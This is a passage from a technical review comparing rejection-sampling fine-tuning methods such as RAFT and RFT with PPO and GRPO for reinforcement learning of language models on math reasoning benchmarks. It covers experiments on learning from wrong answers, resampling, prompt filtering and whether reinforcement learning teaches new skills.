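Newer experiments suggest that the conclusion depends on the models, the rewards and the length of training. When started from an SFT model, PPO reached its best accuracy after only about 60 batches of new answers. *From Trial-and-Error to Improvement* (2025) compared newer 7B models and also found that reinforcement learning mainly improved single-try accuracy, though it changed which problems the model could solve. Well-designed changes to the training signal, including richer rewards, can also help. *Reasoning with Exploration* (2025) favoured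 tokens where the model was uncertain, and the trained model exceeded the base model's pass@k ceiling on the 2025 AIME, a difficult high school competition. *Pass@k Training for Adaptively Balancing Exploration and Exploitation of Large Reasoning Models* (2025) got more varied answers by rewarding pass@k directly. In *Save the Good Prefix* (2026), feedback on individual steps raised both single-try accuracy and pass@k above GRPO's.

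### The argument from deterministic environments

Havrilla and colleagues also suggest that expert iteration does well because math problems are deterministic, meaning that adding a given token to an answer always leads to the same next state. In a random environment, imitating the best outcomes can mean imitating actions that succeeded by luck. *When does return-conditioned supervised learning work for offline reinforcement learning?* (Brandfonbrener, Bietti and colleagues, 2022) gives an example in which one action always earns 0.9, while another earns 1 a tenth of the time and 0 otherwise. A method that keeps only samples with a reward of 1 will learn to choose the second action, even though that action earns 0.1 on average.

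For methods that imitate high-reward behaviour, Brandfonbrener and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and the right target reward, the shortfall from the best possible policy is at most

ε (1/α + 3) H²

where ε measures how random the environment is, α is the chance that the data reach the target reward, and H is the number of steps. In a deterministic environment ε is zero, so the shortfall disappears as long as α is above zero.

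With limited data, determinism isn't enough for expert iteration to work well. Brandfonbrener and colleagues construct a deterministic problem in which imitation needs about 10^(H/2) samples because good sequences are rare. Expert iteration therefore also depends on exploration, since it needs a model that already produces correct answers reasonably often.

The evidence that PPO does better in random environments is weak. Havrilla and colleagues cite Bhargava, Chitnis and colleagues (2023), in *When should we prefer Decision Transformers for Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, but that study compares methods that learn from a fixed dataset and doesn't test PPO. Determinism can't explain why PPO won in AlpacaFarm, because writing a chat answer scored by a fixed reward model is as deterministic as solving a math problem.

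### Why PPO might do better on preferences

Havrilla and colleagues explain the preference results differently. They propose that PPO's KL penalty and clipping limit over-optimization of an unreliable reward model, while expert iteration has no such protection.

Havrilla et al. cite three papers as evidence that PPO does better on preferences, but only AlpacaFarm shows it beating expert iteration. In the translation experiments they cite, ReST achieved higher reward than PPO. Kirk, Mediratta and colleagues tested best-of-16 sampling instead of expert iteration in *Understanding the Effects of RLHF on LLM Generalisation and Diversity* (2023). Best-of-16 beat PPO on summarization but lost on instruction following. The instruction-following result isn't independent evidence, because the models came from AlpacaFarm.

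There is little evidence that the KL penalty works as proposed. When Gao and colleagues varied it, the effect was much like stopping training early. The penalty did not improve true quality at any given distance from the starting model, though they warn that this may depend on their hyperparameters. Clipping has slightly more support. PPO without a KL penalty reached a higher peak in true quality than best-of-n sampling. They also note that PPO's built-in limit on each update seemed to cause less over-optimization than an explicit penalty, though they didn't know why.

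PPO may need the KL penalty even when there is no reward model to exploit. Havrilla and colleagues computed rewards by checking answers, yet they found the penalty critical for preventing collapse after about a hundred updates.

In Havrilla et al.'s version of expert iteration, restarting from the base model each round may also limit drift. *Language Model Alignment with Elastic Reset* (2023) found that periodically resetting a model during reinforcement learning gave higher reward with less drift, without changing the training objective. The protection is only partial, because answers from earlier rounds carry over.

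Over-optimization also probably doesn't explain why expert iteration lost to PPO in AlpacaFarm. Expert iteration trained the model to imitate the best of 16 answers, and best-of-n sampling peaked at about n = 16. A model that copied this selection perfectly would have a KL divergence of only about 1.8 from the SFT model. Expert iteration scored below best-of-n sampling, so it more likely optimized too little than too much.

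## Later experiments on what causes the gap

Expert iteration and PPO differed in so many ways in Havrilla et al.'s study that no single difference can explain the results. Later experiments change fewer things at once and test three possible causes of a gap: learning from wrong answers, resampling from the current model, and concentrating on certain prompts. Most use GRPO instead of PPO, and all the main ones score answers with a verifier.

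### Learning from wrong answers

Xiong and colleagues compared RAFT with GRPO and PPO, using about 860,000 math problems. RAFT drew new samples at every iteration, so its training data was as recent as GRPO's. The figures below are average accuracy on three math benchmarks.

| Method | Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Llama-3.2-3B |
|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 23.6% | 13.1% |
| RAFT | 52.3% | 25.9% |
| PPO | 52.5% | 26.9% |
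| REINFORCE | 53.9% | 24.2% |
| RAFT++ | 56.1% | 27.6% |
| GRPO | 56.3% | 28.4% |

RAFT, which trains only on correct answers, almost tied with PPO on the Qwen model. RAFT++ came within a point of GRPO on both models. The results have no error bars, so gaps this small are weak evidence that one method is better than another.

RAFT++ adds PPO's probability ratio ρ and clipping to RAFT. RAFT can make several updates on each batch, so later updates use answers from a slightly older model, and the ratio corrects for this. RAFT with the ratio but no clipping did worse than plain RAFT, so the clipping was essential. RAFT++ beat RAFT by 3.8 points on Qwen, so most of GRPO's 4-point lead over RAFT probably did not come from training on wrong answers.

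Wrong answers seem to matter more later in training. RAFT++ learned faster than GRPO for about 100 iterations, then slowed, and GRPO overtook it. Xiong and colleagues attribute this to a rapid fall in entropy, a measure of how widely the model spreads its probability over possible next tokens. A low-entropy model keeps writing similar answers, so resampling finds few new solutions. When they let token probabilities rise by 28% instead of 20% before clipping, the Llama model's entropy was more stable and RAFT++ did better late in training. Wrong answers may therefore help partly by keeping the model's output varied, which other techniques can also do.

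Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B using only the right answers in one run and only the wrong ones in another. They used 7,500 problems, with eight freshly sampled answers to each.

| Training | MATH, pass@1 | MATH, pass@256 | AIME 2025, pass@1 | AIME 2025, pass@256 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% | 6.1% | 46.7% |
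| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% | 11.6% | 43.3% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% | 10.0% | 53.3% |
| PPO | 76.6% | 96.3% | 8.5% | 43.3% |
| GRPO | 76.3% | 95.5% | 10.3% | 50.0% |
| Both, right answers at a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% | 10.6% | 56.7% |

Training only on wrong answers came within a point of PPO and GRPO on MATH and kept the base model's pass@256, while training only on right answers lowered pass@256 by nearly 6 points. The AIME differences are less reliable because the exam has 30 problems, so each is worth 3.3 points.

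Zhu and colleagues explain this by looking at a single token. Suppose the model gives three possible next tokens probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2, and samples the first. If the answer turns out to be right, the update raises the first token's logit (its score before conversion to a probability) in proportion to 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25. It lowers the other two in proportion to 0.15 and 0.10, even if they would also have led to a correct answer. If the answer is wrong, the signs flip, so the first token's logit falls and the others rise in proportion to their existing probabilities. Updates from wrong answers also stop once the model no longer makes mistakes on a problem, which protects it from becoming overconfident.

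Training on wrong answers alone only works if the model's alternatives are good. In *RL in Name Only?*, Samineni, Kalwar and colleagues (2025) also trained two small Qwen models this way. The models did well on GSM8K but scored zero on Countdown, a puzzle where the solver combines a few given numbers using basic arithmetic to reach a target. Both models started near zero on Countdown, so they may have had no good alternatives to shift towards. That can't be the full explanation, though, because the smaller model also started near zero on GSM8K and reached 55%.

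Samineni and colleagues argue more broadly that GRPO is little more than filtered fine-tuning. With right-or-wrong scores, and leaving out clipping and the KL penalty, GRPO's weights depend only on the group's success rate p:

correct: √((1 − p)/p)  wrong: −√(p/(1 − p))

A simpler method that gives right and wrong answers equal weight performed about as well as GRPO in most tests. But that method still learns from wrong answers, which rejection sampling discards, so its success doesn't show that rejection sampling is enough.

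Their version that trains only on correct answers is much closer to RAFT. It trailed GRPO by 3 to 5 points on GSM8K with all four models tested. On Countdown, it trailed by 18 points with Qwen2.5-1.5B but led by 6 points with Qwen2.5-0.5B and by 1 point with Llama-3.2-3B.

Carrino, Sassella and colleagues ran the most direct test in *Are Complicated Loss Functions Necessary for Teaching LLMs to Reason?* (2026). They changed GRPO only by setting every negative advantage to zero. They also tested RAFT. They trained all the models on 1,800 GSM8K problems, with eight answers per problem. The figures are averages over five English-language math benchmarks.

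| Method | Qwen2.5-0.5B | Qwen2.5-1.5B | Llama-3.2-1B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 19.8% | 32.8% | 17.2% |
| GRPO | 25.6% | 37.3% | 20.1% |
| GRPO, positive advantages only | 17.0% | 35.7% | 19.8% |
| RAFT | 8.7% | 36.0% | 19.0% |

(The paper gives 13.4% for the starting Llama model, but its five scores average 17.2%.)

Negative feedback was necessary only for the smallest model, although Carrino and colleagues conclude that it is "indispensable". Without it, that model began writing very short, useless answers within 20 steps. The two larger models still improved, but by less than with GRPO. The average understates RAFT's deficit on Qwen2.5-1.5B, because two extra correct answers on a 40-problem test offset deficits of about 4 points on both GSM8K and MATH.

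The reward may have contributed to the collapse. Answers earned 1 point for being correct and 0.1 for following the required format, and RAFT trained on the top-ranked answer to each prompt. When all eight answers were wrong, as would often happen with a weak model, RAFT could have trained the model on a wrong answer because it was well formatted.

The kind of wrong answer may also matter. *Not All Negative Samples Are Equal* (2026) cites earlier evidence that models learn more from near misses than from random errors, and proposes training a separate model to generate plausible wrong answers.

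### Resampling from the current model

In the studies above, the methods that learn only from correct answers received a steady supply of new ones. Chaudhry tested whether one large batch from the starting model is enough. The task was a synthetic counting problem in which the model applies several filters and transformations to a range of integers and reports a result such as the median. Chaudhry trained Qwen3-4B-Base on three sets of prompts, with three runs per method on each. The curated set contained the 73 mixed-difficulty prompts, which the base model had solved in one to seven of eight tries.

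| Prompts | Single-round RFT | GRPO | GRPO's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 easy | 65.9% | 74.3% | 8.4 (4.8 to 12.1) |
| 100 mixed | 69.6% | 78.8% | 9.2 (4.8 to 13.7) |
| 73 curated | 66.9% | 77.8% | 10.9 (6.7 to 15.1) |

RFT and GRPO had equal numbers of rollouts on the easy and mixed sets, but on the curated set RFT had 14,016 and GRPO had 19,200. Chaudhry planned the curated comparison in advance but added the other two after seeing the test results.

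Poor tuning probably doesn't explain RFT's low scores, since Chaudhry tried nine settings for RFT on each prompt set and only one for GRPO. But the base model already scored 67.3%, so RFT barely improved on it, and GRPO's lead over RFT is about as large as GRPO's total gain over the base model. The experiment shows that this version of RFT didn't work, but not how far a successful version would fall short of GRPO.

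Resampling over three rounds of RFT on the curated prompts raised accuracy to 70.1%, closing 3.2 points of the 10.9-point gap. That gain is uncertain, because evaluating the same model on a different machine could change its accuracy by up to 2.3 points. The remaining 7.7 points could come from GRPO's learning from wrong answers, its 300 refreshes, its higher learning rate or its extra rollouts.

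RAFT++ resampled at every iteration in Xiong et al.'s experiment and nearly matched GRPO, which suggests that three rounds may be too few. The number of prompts may also explain the gap. Xiong et al. used hundreds of thousands of prompts, while Chaudhry's RFT made several passes over answers to at most 100. An RFT run that resampled at every step on Chaudhry's prompts would help separate these explanations, but the study didn't include one.

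GRPO scored higher than RFT but wrote longer answers, and more of its answers hit the length limit and counted as wrong. Even if every cut-off RFT answer had been right, GRPO would still have led by at least 6 points. On a set of harder problems, the limit cut off so many GRPO answers that Chaudhry drew no conclusion.

Training with GRPO took more GPU-hours than RFT on the mixed prompts (27 compared with 7) but fewer on the easy prompts (15.5 compared with 21). These figures leave out RFT's tuning runs and the initial sampling that all its runs shared.

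### Which prompts carry the training signal

Xiong and colleagues think GRPO beats plain REINFORCE mainly because it ignores prompts whose answers are all wrong. Their version of REINFORCE weights each right answer +1 and each wrong answer −1.

When the model can't solve a prompt at all, every possible answer has a weight of −1, so the expected update is zero. But the model samples only four answers, and lowering their probability pushes it in a direction that depends on which four were sampled. These prompts therefore add noise without teaching the model anything. When Xiong and colleagues tested this on the Llama model, removing prompts whose sampled answers were all wrong raised the training reward substantially, while removing those whose answers were all right had little effect.

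One of their results doesn't fit this explanation well. Subtracting each prompt's mean reward also gives zero weight to prompts whose sampled answers are all wrong, but that change alone didn't improve the reward.

Filtering out prompts where every answer is wrong can't explain any advantage GRPO has over RAFT, because RAFT with a verifier already discards them. When every answer is right, GRPO ignores the prompt, but RAFT continues to imitate the answers, which may make its answers lose variety faster. With both kinds of prompt removed, REINFORCE matched GRPO's accuracy, at 56.4% on Qwen and 28.5% on Llama.

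RFT scored 2.7 points lower when trained only on prompts with a mix of right and wrong answers than when trained on the full mixed set, a difference close to the measurement noise. Chaudhry had predicted that this selection would recover most of GRPO's lead. A fixed selection imitates GRPO's filter poorly because the filter changes as the model learns. On the full mixed set, the share of groups with identical scores rose from under 30% at the start of training to over 60% at the end.

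The balance of answers between prompts may matter more than which prompts are included. In Chaudhry's experiment, GRPO's gains came mostly on hard problems. On the 100 hard test problems, the base model scored 29%, the single-round RFT models 23% to 30%, and the GRPO models 41% to 58%. Hard prompts supplied less than 8% of RFT's training answers on the mixed set, so RFT had little chance to learn from them. Chaudhry didn't test capping the answers kept per prompt, which would have reduced this imbalance.

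Yao, Hao and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Chain-of-Thought Reasoners via Gradient Variance Minimization in Rejection Sampling and RL*, addressed the imbalance by changing how many answers each prompt gets. Their rule makes the number proportional to

G / √(p + α/p^(β−1))

where p is the model's success rate on the prompt, G is the average size of the gradient from its correct answers, and α and β are settings. Harder prompts get more samples, until p becomes so low that the α term dominates and the rule gives up on them.

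On Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, allocating samples this way raised RAFT++ from 36.4% to 39.6%, a larger gain than switching to ordinary GRPO, which scored 38.1%. It also raised GRPO to 40.4%. RAFT++ needed two to four times fewer update steps, though estimating the success rates takes extra sampling. On the 7B model, both methods scored between 49.1% and 49.9% with or without it.

### Whether reinforcement learning teaches new skills

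Havrilla and colleagues argued that neither method explores far beyond the starting model. *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2025) reaches a similar conclusion about reinforcement learning in general. It finds that the base model can already produce the reasoning the trained model uses, and that training often narrows the range of problems the model can solve. The six reinforcement learning algorithms it tested performed similarly, but imitating a stronger model could add new ways of reasoning.

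Chaudhry's results are consistent with this but test it only weakly, because the base model left almost no room for improvement. It solved 98% of the problems at least once in 64 tries (pass@64), and the GRPO models solved about 96%.

The best opposing evidence comes from tasks that require a model to combine skills it already has. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, trained models on Countdown and tracked the structure of their solutions. The models learned to handle problems with more numbers than the training problems had, and to build expressions with new structures. *Composition-RL* (2026) joined pairs of problems so that the second needed the answer to the first. On chains of three problems, a 4B model trained on these pairs reached 69% accuracy, compared with 40% after reinforcement learning on the original problems.

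In *OMEGA* (2025), by contrast, models that had mastered two math skills separately through reinforcement learning usually failed on problems that needed both. The outcomes may differ because *OMEGA* trained models on separate skills, while *Composition-RL* trained them on combined ones. *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training* (2026) supports this explanation, finding that practice on combined tasks carries over to individual skills better than the reverse.

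*Select and Improve* (2026) found that reinforcement learning extended a model's ability from two-part problems to chains of three to five parts, but only if SFT had included some two-part examples. Without them, the model made no progress, even though it knew each step and was trained on combined problems. The paper notes that this conflicts with work by Yuan, Chen and colleagues, who found that reinforcement learning can teach a model to combine skills it already has.

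Rejection sampling also needs some correct answers to start from, and once they appear, either method could in principle build on them. The results above cover only reinforcement learning, so they don't show whether rejection sampling would have taught the same skills.

### What the GRPO results mean for PPO

PPO scored close to GRPO in two of the three studies that ran both. In Zhu et al.'s experiment with Qwen2.5-Math-7B, the two methods' single-try accuracy differed by less than 2 points on each of three benchmarks. Samineni and colleagues found gaps of half a point or less on GSM8K with two larger models. In the third study, by Xiong et al., PPO trailed GRPO by 3.8 points with Qwen and 1.5 with Llama.

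PPO's advantage over training only on correct answers is also inconsistent. In Xiong et al.'s experiment, PPO roughly tied with RAFT and did worse than RAFT++. In Zhu et al.'s experiment, PPO's pass@1 was 2.5 points higher than that of training only on correct answers on MATH, but 3.1 points lower on AIME. PPO had a clearer advantage in the variety of its answers, with a pass@256 on MATH 5 points higher.

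The findings about wrong answers should apply to PPO, at least in direction, because PPO also learns from wrong answers. Those about prompt filtering are harder to apply to it, because its critic lets it update the model even on prompts whose answers all get the same score. Chaudhry didn't test PPO, so the 8-to-11-point gap is evidence only about GRPO. PPO might have done worse in that experiment, since its critic would have had to learn from answers to at most 100 prompts.
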